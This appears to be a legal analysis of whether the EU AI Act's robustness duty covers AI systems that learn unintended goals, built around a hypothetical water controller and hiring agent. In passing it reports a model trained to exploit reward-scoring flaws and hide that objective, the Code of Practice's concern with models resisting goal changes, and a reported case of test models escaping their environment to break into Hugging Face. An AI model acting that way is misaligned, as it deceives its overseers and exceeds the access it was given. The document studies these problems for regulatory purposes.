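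Formal methods can do more for a small system. AESIA distinguishes "local" checks, which examine inputs close to particular examples, from "global" guarantees, which hold for every input in a specified range. The water company could try to prove mathematically that the controller opens a district's valve whenever that district's reading falls below 2.5 bar. The proof would fail for a controller that followed only the gauge, and the failed case would show which district it neglected, without anyone having to guess the proxy beforehand.

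A controller also has to keep the pressure safe over many steps, because one valve movement affects the next reading. AESIA uses "reachability" for whether a system's decisions can lead to a desired state or one it should avoid. An analysis of the original controller might show that it never lets the pressure become unsafe. But that result would not hold for the extended network if the engineers used a model of the old one. They have to include the extension in the analysis as well as in training.

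These checks are mature enough for an authority to expect them from the provider of a small controller. AESIA refers to a 2023 international standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, and considers local and global robustness equally important for high-risk systems. It also says that these methods can require a lot of computing power and do not always scale to larger systems. There is no comparable way to prove that a hiring agent built on a large language model will prefer able applicants, partly because nobody can express "able" as a precise condition on the text of a CV.

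### Limiting what the system may do

A provider can also restrict a system's actions without knowing its goal. AESIA's example is an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep each delivery within the manufacturer's recommended doses. If the pump had learned a wrong goal, this limit would prevent the most dangerous overdoses. Engineers have long placed fixed limits on automatic machinery, so a provider could hardly call the technique experimental.

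But an upper limit does not help when the harm comes from doing too little. A pump that never exceeds the maximum dose could still give a patient no insulin, and the water controller leaves two districts unprotected without making any forbidden movement. The company would need to require some actions as well as prohibit others, for example by making the controller open a valve when a district's pressure is low.

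The provider of the hiring program could have a person decide every rejection. This connects robustness with the separate duty of human oversight, and it protects applicants only if the reviewer looks at more than the program's ranking.

### Auditing a model's goal

Researchers have also begun to test whether auditors can discover a model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring programs used to train such models. The model did whatever it believed these programs would score highly, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

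Three of the teams found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used tools that break the model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions and read its answers. A provider usually has more access than that, including to its own model and training records, though a company that builds a product on someone else's language model may not have that access.

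The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the objective, and it left clear traces in the training data. A goal that arises by accident may leave none. The water controller's training data would contain no statement about following a gauge, only readings from ten districts where pressure happened to rise and fall with the gauge. One successful exercise also cannot show how often auditors would miss a wrong goal in a product or report one that isn't there.

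Under the definition in CEN-CENELEC's draft, such audits are therefore hard to call generally accepted good practice for high-risk systems. An authority would struggle to penalise a provider just for not trying to read a model's goal from the model's internal activity. It could more easily object if the provider had not searched its own training data for obvious proxies, since that requires no experimental tools.

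The draft's note says only that the state of the art does not *necessarily* include experimental research, so an authority could still argue that a particular method had become established. Nolte and colleagues add that providers must regularly reassess the appropriate level of robustness, because risk management continues after the sale. If several companies adopted these audits and showed how reliably the audits found goals nobody had planted, skipping one might be excusable for a hiring agent first sold in 2028 but a breach of Article 15 for a new one sold in 2031.

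## Will the technical standards settle the question?

A harmonised standard could set out which tests a water company has to run on its controller and what results are good enough. But the standard on robustness, which matters most for wrong goals, does not yet have a public draft. Once the standard exists, it will probably shape what providers do, but it can't settle what "errors, faults or inconsistencies" means.

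### What the Commission asked for

The Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standardisation bodies, to produce these standards, and their joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, drafts them. The first request, M/593, dates from May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request, C(2025) 3871, to match the final Act.

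In its new robustness item, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)", but does not explain those elements. The engineers drafting the standard therefore have to interpret the same undefined words as a court would.

The European Commission's earlier *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) gave a little more guidance. It would have required the robustness standard to consider "relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies", as well as the system's interactions with its environment. A learned goal can be a source of errors even if it is not itself an error, so this wording would have fit the water controller. But the Commission had not endorsed the draft, and the quoted phrase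 does not appear in the 2025 request.

The general conditions in the 2025 request are more useful. The drafters must fully consider the Act's recitals, including Recital 75, which refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". They may not contradict the Act's definitions, or define a word the Act leaves open, such as "fault", in a way that contradicts the lawmakers' intent. If a definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, an annex to the standard (Annex Z) must state that the Act's definition prevails. A European standard could therefore borrow the international definition of performance as a "measurable result", but a provider using the standard to comply with the Act would still have to measure performance against the intended purpose.

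The request also keeps the broad meaning of accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak welcomed this definition when it appeared in M/593 (*ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, 2023).

In the 2025 version, the European Commission adds that the standard must require providers to "validate the effectiveness" of their accuracy metrics. The water company would then have to show that a steady gauge indicates safe pressure in the districts. That could expose the gauge-only controller before it was sold, because the pressure in two of its simulated districts never followed the gauge. The requirement would help less with the original controller, since the gauge was a valid indicator in every network the company simulated.

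### Where the robustness standard stands

The work is well behind schedule. M/593 set a deadline of April 2025, which its replacement extended to 31 August 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states, gives the new deadline as August 2026, which differs from the date in the decision.

One reason for the delay is a shortage of experts. On StandICT.eu, a website for standards experts, the appeal *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* describes the search for specialists in accuracy and robustness as urgent. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

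Robustness is covered by prEN 18229, a series of draft European standards called the AI trustworthiness framework. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that accuracy and robustness would form Part 2. The draft was due to go to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, on 11 February 2026. JTC 21 has since rearranged the series.

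| Part | Plan in December 2025 | Arrangement by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | Robustness |

Sources still disagree about the title of Part 2. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same abstract under the title "Transparency". Luxembourg's standards body also uses that title in its July 2026 list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The German title is probably left over from the old plan. DIN now has separate projects for accuracy and robustness. Both began on 4 August 2026, and neither entry lists a draft.

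Other standards are further along. The quality management standard is already published, according to Portail Qualité, and a draft on cybersecurity was available by July 2026, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows. CEN-CENELEC submitted the risk management draft for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 30 March 2027, nearly eleven months later. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by about 10 January 2027 to be published by 2 December 2027, when the duties for systems like the controller begin.

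The Commission would then still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It would probably also have to extend or replace its request, which expires on 28 February 2027. The water company may well have to sell its controller before there is a standard to follow.

### The draft on risk management

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, supports Article 9 rather than Article 15, but it is the best public evidence of how JTC 21 approaches danger.

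CEN-CENELEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or infrastructure counts as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with those rights. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment face a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

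These definitions apply even when nothing has broken. The water controller's reliance on one gauge is a hazard because it could make people ill. A hazardous situation arises when residents of the two districts depend on pipes with unsafe pressure. The definitions fit the gauge-only controller equally well, since they do not depend on whether the company chose the right reward or whether the network changed.

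The draft's contents list starts the identification of risks with the intended purpose, followed by foreseeable misuse, the system's risk-related characteristics and then hazards. This is a sensible order for finding a wrong goal, because the provider has to know what the system is for before it can notice the system doing something else. But a provider could complete all these steps without asking what its system had learned to pursue.

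Annex A gives examples of hazards and the harm they can lead to. CEN and CENELEC sell the 71-page draft, and the free sample stops before this annex, so readers of the sample can't tell whether any example describes a learned objective that differs from the intended purpose. Even if one does, it wouldn't add a requirement, because the annex is "informative", meaning it only illustrates the requirements.

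A fuller catalogue of risks may follow. ETUC reported that JTC 21 had set aside earlier contributions to the catalogue to finish the main draft sooner, and that it planned to start work on the catalogue in 2026. An entry on learned proxies would prompt providers to look for them, although a catalogue would not normally impose requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines continuous learning as "incremental training" during operation, which could narrow the treatment of feedback loops. A recruitment agent that writes notes about finished tasks and reads them later probably doesn't meet that definition, because nobody trains it further. The Commission wants all the standards to share one set of terms, so the same definition may reappear in the robustness standard. The Court could still decide that such an agent "continues to learn" under Article 15(4).

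### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series tests

Until the European standard is ready, engineers can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Kyrkou and Savva (2026) collected 886 standards for a research project in *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards*. They chose the first two parts of this series for closer study, which they considered directly applicable to assessing neural networks.

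According to Tamponi and colleagues' summary, Part 1 gives an overview of three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure lost performance, formal methods provide proofs but need restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods in more detail. Part 3, which was in its final draft stages in December 2025, covers how to select and apply statistical methods.

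Engineers could use any of these methods to look for a wrong goal, but they would still have to work out for themselves which conditions to change, as the researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

The series also covers only neural networks, so a hiring program built from decision trees falls outside it. CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 1 as a European document, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity. Under the 2025 request, the two bodies may base a harmonised standard on an international one only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

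### Should each sector have its own standard?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act leaves robustness underspecified, because Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds. They doubt that one general standard can fill the gap, because if it is too abstract, providers will choose whichever tests suit them and comply only superficially.

They compare two studies of programs that detect disease in medical images. Both programs used the same broad type of neural network. In the first study, researchers tested whether a program that recognised kidney cancer in tissue samples could withstand six kinds of deliberately misleading input. In the second, researchers trained a program to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured how well the program still separated sick patients from healthy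 ones.

Passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a program could pass the other. The tuberculosis test is more likely to expose a wrong goal, because a program might have learned to recognise some feature of the Chinese hospital's images that happened to accompany the disease. In American images, that feature might be missing or might also appear in healthy patients.

As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would establish shared principles and terms. Standards for particular fields would then list the changes a system must withstand, with their causes and possible countermeasures. The standardisation bodies would also maintain a repository of good tests and benchmarks, where providers could add new methods and report their experience.

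The proposal would help with the original water controller. A standard for water networks could list "a district gets its own supply" among the changes to test, so each company would not have to think of it alone. If one company discovered that its controller relied on a gauge, others could learn from the report. The proposal would help less with a proxy nobody has found yet. It would do little for the gauge-only controller, because that problem is present before anything changes.

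The larger obstacle is the work involved. JTC 21 has struggled to find enough experts for one standard on robustness, and this plan would require many standards. The Commission's request leaves room for the plan, since it permits sector-specific specifications and requires the standards to include at least a range of technical options. A few detailed examples in a general standard might be a more realistic start.

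### What following a standard would prove

The European Commission notes that a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Annex Z must identify any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. How the presumption applies to a system that pursues the wrong goal would therefore depend on what the robustness standard contained.

Suppose a technical standard required providers to test whether their systems rely on proxies. A water company that ran those tests properly and met the standard's criteria could rely on the presumption of conformity, while one that ignored them would need other evidence that its controller was as resilient as possible.

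Now suppose the standard was presented as covering all of Article 15(4), but required only tests with noisy sensors and missing data. The original controller would pass, and the company could rely on the presumption even after two districts lost their protection. An authority could still try to rebut the presumption, but would have to prove that the controller did not meet the Article. If Annex Z excluded learned goals, the presumption would not cover them, and the dispute over the Article's words would continue.

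The standard would not change what the Article means in any of these cases. Only the Court of Justice can settle that, so a standards committee cannot narrow the legal duty by defining "fault" as a broken part. If that definition contradicted the lawmakers' intent, it would also violate the Commission's request, and the Commission should refuse to cite the standard.

ETUC reported that the Commission would assess every requested standard before public enquiry, and that its review of the cybersecurity draft had led to a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission could also ask for the robustness standard to include a test for learned proxies. But its approval would not bind the Court, which could still find that a cited standard requires less than the Article does.

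A standard may have more influence as evidence of the state of the art, which is what engineers generally accept as good practice. If the standard included a test for proxies, an authority could expect a provider using its own methods to do something equally effective. Without such a test in the standard, a provider could argue that testing for proxies was not yet established practice. A court might accept that argument for advanced audits of a language model, but the argument should be weaker for an easy change to a simulation.

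People affected by these systems may eventually be able to read the standards for free. In March 2024, the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, a ruling the Commission cites in its 2025 request. With free access, a rejected job applicant could check whether the standard required any test for the kind of mistake the hiring program made.

### The Commission's guidelines

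Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could address wrong goals more directly than a standard, because their purpose is to explain the law. The Commission could build on its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which already describe objectives that arise from training data.

In December 2025, ETUC described preparations for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on reporting serious incidents. The Commission published the draft on high-risk systems in May 2026 but left compliance with the requirements to a separate document. It does not appear to have published a draft of that document by October 2026.

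A worked example would be especially useful. The Commission could describe a system that performs well in training by relying on a proxy, then fails when conditions change even though no part is broken, and explain whether Article 15(4) applies. The Court could disagree, but providers would know how authorities were likely to read the Article and would find it harder to argue that a later fine was unforeseeable. If the guidelines appeared soon enough, the engineers who have just begun work on the robustness standard could also design tests for that example.

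## Which other legal duties cover a wrong goal, and what depends on the answer?

Even if the Court of Justice read "errors, faults or inconsistencies" narrowly, the water company would have other duties under the AI Act towards the residents of the two districts. Most of these duties depend on a risk, a harm or poor performance, so an authority could enforce them without finding a fault in the controller.

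| Duty | What triggers it | Does it need a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A known or reasonably foreseeable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | No |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The sale of any high-risk system | No |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The sale of any high-risk system | No |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | No, but it needs a breach |
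| Incident reporting (Article 73) | An "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to serious harm | Probably not |

### Managing the risk before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its system poses when customers use it for its intended purpose. The Act's definition of risk does not depend on what causes the harm. The company therefore had to consider whether some districts might lose their protection after an extension, but it did not have to predict that the controller would learn to follow the central gauge. The risk was foreseeable because cities often extend their water networks and researchers had published experiments on goal misgeneralization years before the sale.

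The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. The company could have used both, by varying its simulation and by telling utilities which kinds of network it had simulated. The gauge-only controller is an even clearer case because its reward ignored the districts.

Article 9 mainly prescribes a process, however, and a careful process can miss something. Suppose the company varies the weather, the demand and the age of the pipes in its simulation, and asks outside engineers to review its list of hazards, but nobody thinks of a district with its own supply. A court might find that the company had complied with Article 9. Article 15 applies to the finished controller, so an authority could still argue that the controller was not "as resilient as possible", although that wording could also excuse a company that understandably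 missed the hazard.

Article 9 is also limited to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The water case involves such a risk, but the program that ranks job applicants might not. The program would threaten a fundamental right if it favoured men. If it favours people who write their CVs in a certain style, good applicants lose jobs for an arbitrary reason, but it is much less clear that anyone's fundamental rights are at risk. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness without that limit, so it could cover wrong goals that Article 9 does not.

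### What a human overseer can notice

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. An engineer who expects ten safe districts and sees only eight has noticed unexpected performance, whether or not the controller has a fault.

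But engineers can notice this only if they can see the pressure in each district. If the control room displays only the central gauge, everything looks normal while two districts have unsafe pressure. The company should therefore display each district's pressure and set an alarm for unsafe levels. The utility would then discover the gauge-only controller's problem on the first day.

Before the extension, an overseer would see nothing wrong with the original controller. Article 14(2) describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite the other requirements, so the company can't use oversight to replace better training. Oversight is also weaker for the hiring program, because a recruiter sees a plausible list of applicants and never meets the good ones near the bottom. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too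 much on a machine's output, but the recruiter would not know from that alone which trait the program had learned to favour.

### Monitoring and correction after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The text in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) allows the data to come from deployers. The Act measures performance against the intended purpose, so the company should ask the utility for pressure readings from every district, not just from the central gauge.

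Spain's AI supervisor has written a guide to this duty. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends continuous monitoring with automatic alerts, so that providers are ready for sudden changes in behaviour and for problems caused by old training data or "inadequate training". A simulation with only one kind of network could reasonably count as inadequate training.

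The Commission had been due to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027. The water company will then have three months to use them before its duties begin. Because the template is voluntary, the company can choose its own indicators and could choose the wrong ones.

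Corrective action under Article 20 depends more on how courts interpret Article 15. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, disable it, withdraw it or recall it, and inform its customers. If the original controller breaches Article 15, the company must act as soon as it learns about the two districts. It must also warn other cities that use the same model, even if they have not yet extended their networks.

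Even if Article 15 does not cover the controller, the company could not claim for long that it has broken no rule and has nothing to correct. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's lifecycle, and once the utility has reported the unsafe pressure, the risk is known. A company that then did nothing would breach Article 9, and this breach would trigger Article 20.

Article 82 also lets authorities act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. An authority can order the provider to remove the danger, so it could protect the two districts without first deciding what a fault is. But it must discover the problem and evaluate the system before it can give the order.

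### Is a competent system "malfunctioning"?

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

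In everyday English, a machine that malfunctions has usually stopped working properly. The controller moves its valves quickly and precisely, so the company could deny any malfunction. The commentary *AI Act incident notification* questions whether member states can interpret the definition uniformly.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "malfunction" broadly. A malfunction can be "any function of the AI system not performing as intended" or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. The draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It treats the difference between "incident" and "malfunction" as one of emphasis, so a dispute over "malfunctioning" would rarely decide whether a provider had to report.

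Both controllers meet the first part of that description, because the company intended to protect all ten districts. The gauge-only controller might not meet the second part if the documentation specified only a steady gauge, but the draft requires only one part. The draft also includes several examples in which nothing has broken. In one, a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poor areas. In another, a system ranks pipe replacements using a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of a neighbourhood, which delays safe water for disadvantaged groups.

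These examples suggest that the European Commission thinks a serious incident can occur without a breakdown. They don't show that the systems had learned a goal their makers didn't intend, since someone may have chosen the proxies deliberately. But it would be odd for a duty to cover a system with a badly chosen proxy and exclude one that learned the same proxy during training.

The word "malfunctioning" also appears in the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the Commission's example of software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component, even if the provider mentions only efficiency, because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Such software could also produce carbon monoxide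 while working well towards the wrong goal, for example by reducing the flame's air supply to save gas, and the definition would not cover that danger if "malfunctioning" meant only breakdowns.

A court could read "malfunction" broadly for reporting and still read "fault" in Article 15 more narrowly. Reporting is meant to give authorities an early warning, and an unnecessary report places little burden on a provider. Article 15 governs the design of the product itself, and a breach can keep the product off the market. The argument for giving "fault" the same broad meaning is that both words appear in the same law and that the Commission's phrase "as intended" closely matches the problem of a wrong goal. The Commission's guidance would not bind the court in either case.

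In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes a single system with a single failure. They cite pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone coordinating them. Each program may have worked as its owner wished. They want the final guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can also arise from interaction between systems. Two water controllers that shared a reservoir could cause the same problem, because an investigator who examined only one of them might find nothing wrong.

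### Who would report the unsafe water?

The provider ordinarily has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The deadline falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's draft, water contamination is one sign that a disruption is irreversible. The loss of pressure in two districts could therefore require a report within two days if dirty water had entered the pipes.

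But later in the same draft, the Commission largely exempts water systems. Article 73(9) limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties. Operators of critical infrastructure have such duties under two directives, one on the resilience of critical entities and one on cybersecurity. The Commission concludes that the AI Act requires providers of AI systems for water, gas, electricity and similar services to report only breaches of fundamental rights. On that view, the company would not have to report that residents had become ill, unless the neglect of the two districts also amounted to discrimination or another serious interference with fundamental rights.

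This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 73(9), which refers to *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties. In the water case, the utility has those duties, but the company that made the controller may not. The utility would report a disruption of its service to the authority for critical infrastructure. If the company were exempt, nobody would have to tell the AI authority that a product used in other cities had learned to follow one gauge. This would prevent the early warning that the European Commission gives as a main objective of reporting.

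Investigating a wrong goal also requires preserving the evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions changes to decision-making algorithms and the overwriting of training data. The controller's learned parameters are the best evidence of its goal, and retraining would replace them. The company could first help the utility control the valves by hand, then notify the authority, keep a copy of the controller, and only then retrain it.

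The guidance may still change. The European Commission's *AI Act* announcement invited comments on it until 7 November 2025. Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft in August 2026 in its overview, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Sources also disagree about when the monitoring and reporting duties begin. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and these duties are in Articles 72 and 73, in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats both articles as having applied since 2 August 2026 to systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I. Latvijas Banka instead applies the postponed dates for high-risk systems to the reporting duty. The later dates make more sense, because the postponed rules include those that classify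 a system as high-risk. The controller goes on sale after 2 December 2027, so the dispute does not affect it.

### The rules for the largest models

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack. Nolte and colleagues point out that these duties include cybersecurity but not robustness.

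Recital 110, in the chapter's preamble, nevertheless comes closer to describing a wrong goal than anything in Article 15. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source.

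The Code also directs providers to consider a model's "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) as well as its capabilities. The propensities include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. A provider that followed the Code would therefore have to consider whether its model tended to pursue a goal nobody intended, even if the model had no fault. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

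A case from July 2026 illustrates how the two sets of rules differ. Models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. The models were competent and OpenAI had not intended the attack, but that does not establish that the models had misgeneralized a goal.

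Article 73 applies only to systems "placed on the Union market" (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), so it would not have covered a similar escape by a high-risk system during development. The water company could therefore discover during testing that its controller endangered people and have no duty to report it, as long as it did not sell the controller. The incident commitments in the Code, by contrast, apply throughout a model's lifecycle, as act legal explains.

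A model can also become part of a high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring agent on another company's model remains responsible for the agent's compliance with Article 15, even if the wrong goal comes from the model. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

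### Did lawmakers leave alignment out of Article 15 on purpose?

A provider could argue that alignment falls under Article 55 and not under the robustness requirement in Article 15. The lawmakers named alignment in Recital 110 and connected it with duties for the most advanced models, but did not mention it in Article 15. When a law uses different words in different places, courts often assume that the difference is intentional.

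The opposite inference starts from Nolte and colleagues' finding that the largest models have no robustness requirement. The lawmakers therefore had to mention alignment separately if they wanted providers of those models to consider it. High-risk systems already had a robustness requirement, which Recital 75 explained with the broad phrase "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour", and the lawmakers may have thought that this was enough to cover alignment.

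The history of the text weakens the first inference. The words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" were already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added that chapter in later negotiations, so they did not draft the two sets of rules together and decide to put alignment in only one. Recital 110 also lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of large models, yet Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with bias, so listing a risk in Recital 110 does not by itself exclude it from the rules for high-risk systems.

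But there is little evidence for the second inference either. Recital 110 concerns control over very capable models, and nothing in it suggests that the EU legislature was thinking about valves or job applications. The legislature may not have considered whether an ordinary system could learn the wrong goal.

Recital 37 of the more recent Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and "poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. This is some evidence that unpredictable behaviour is not only a matter for general-purpose models. But because the recital lists it separately from robustness, a provider could argue that other requirements, such as risk management, cover it. Neither inference is strong enough to decide what Article 15 means, and a court would do better to rely on the Article's own words and purpose.

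### What changes in the conformity assessment

Before selling its controller, the company must check it against the requirements for high-risk systems, sign a declaration that it conforms, and attach the CE marking. The company's technical documentation must demonstrate compliance. If Article 15 covers wrong goals, the documentation needs evidence about them, such as tests on networks where a district has its own supply. If Article 15 does not cover them, the company still has to document the danger under Article 9, but could treat it as one risk among many and would not have to demonstrate resilience to it.

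Outside organisations called notified bodies assess some of the products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. If Article 15 required evidence about whether a system pursues a wrong goal, a notified body could refuse to certify a product that lacked it. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a high-risk product can avoid the assessment this way only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering *all* the AI Act's requirements for the system. It could not meet that condition without a finished robustness standard or official specifications in its place.

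### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined because it also breaches its general duty under Article 16, which, unlike Article 15, is on the list of provisions that lead directly to the Act's main fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, and the European Union extended this rule in the Omnibus to "small mid-caps", the next size up. With a turnover of €100 million, the water company could be fined up to €3 million if it counted as a small mid-cap and up to €15 million if it did not.

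The same maximum fine applies to breaches of Articles 9, 14 and 20, which also come under Article 16, so deciding that Article 15 covers wrong goals would not raise the company's maximum fine. It would change what the authority had to prove, because the authority could rely on the controller's lack of resilience without having to find a flaw in the company's risk management. The authority must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, which would usually count more heavily against the company that chose the wrong reward.

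Articles 72 and 73 are also missing from the list, so member states set the penalties for breaching them. But for systems the AI Office supervises, it can impose the main fines for a breach of any applicable provision. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so a company that built a hiring agent on its own language model could face these fines for failing to report an incident. The AI Office does not supervise critical infrastructure systems on that basis, so the water company would deal with a national authority.

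### Compensation for the residents

Fines would not compensate a resident who became ill from the water, but she could sue the company under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which expressly treats software as a product. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was negligent.

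A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 10 of the Directive, a court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement and that requirement was meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. Article 15 of the AI Act is mandatory, and protecting health is one of the Act's aims, so unsafe water pressure should meet both conditions. The company could still try to rebut the presumption.

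A broad reading of Article 15 would therefore help the resident considerably. She would have to show that the controller was not resilient enough, but would not have to argue separately about the safety that people can expect. The court could also presume that the defect caused her illness if such a defect typically leads to that kind of damage. The parties would probably still dispute whether dirty water or something else made her ill.

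She would have a good case even on a narrow reading. The Directive requires a court assessing a product whose purpose is to prevent damage to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The controller exists to prevent unsafe pressure, and it failed to do so in two districts. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. A third presumption, for an "obvious malfunction", would help her less, because the controller went wrong without a visible breakdown.

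The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the controller. The Directive allows this defence only if discovery was impossible given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test is stricter than the AI Act's "generally acknowledged" state of the art, because it can include research that companies have not yet adopted. Experiments on wrong goals had been public for years, and a simulation of an extended network would have revealed this one. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions, so it could be available in some countries but not others.

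Member states must transpose the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If a state is late, a resident can't normally rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The controller goes on sale about a year after the deadline. If the company had sold it between December 2026 and December 2027, the new liability rules would have applied but Article 15 would not, so the resident could not have used a breach of Article 15 to establish a presumption of defect.

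The Directive would not help most applicants whom the hiring program wrongly rejected. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not for a lost salary or discrimination as such. Those applicants would have to rely on discrimination law or other national law, where a breach of Article 15 might be useful evidence but would not create the Directive's presumption. The utility could not use the Directive to recover the cost of a burst main either, because only natural persons can claim under it.
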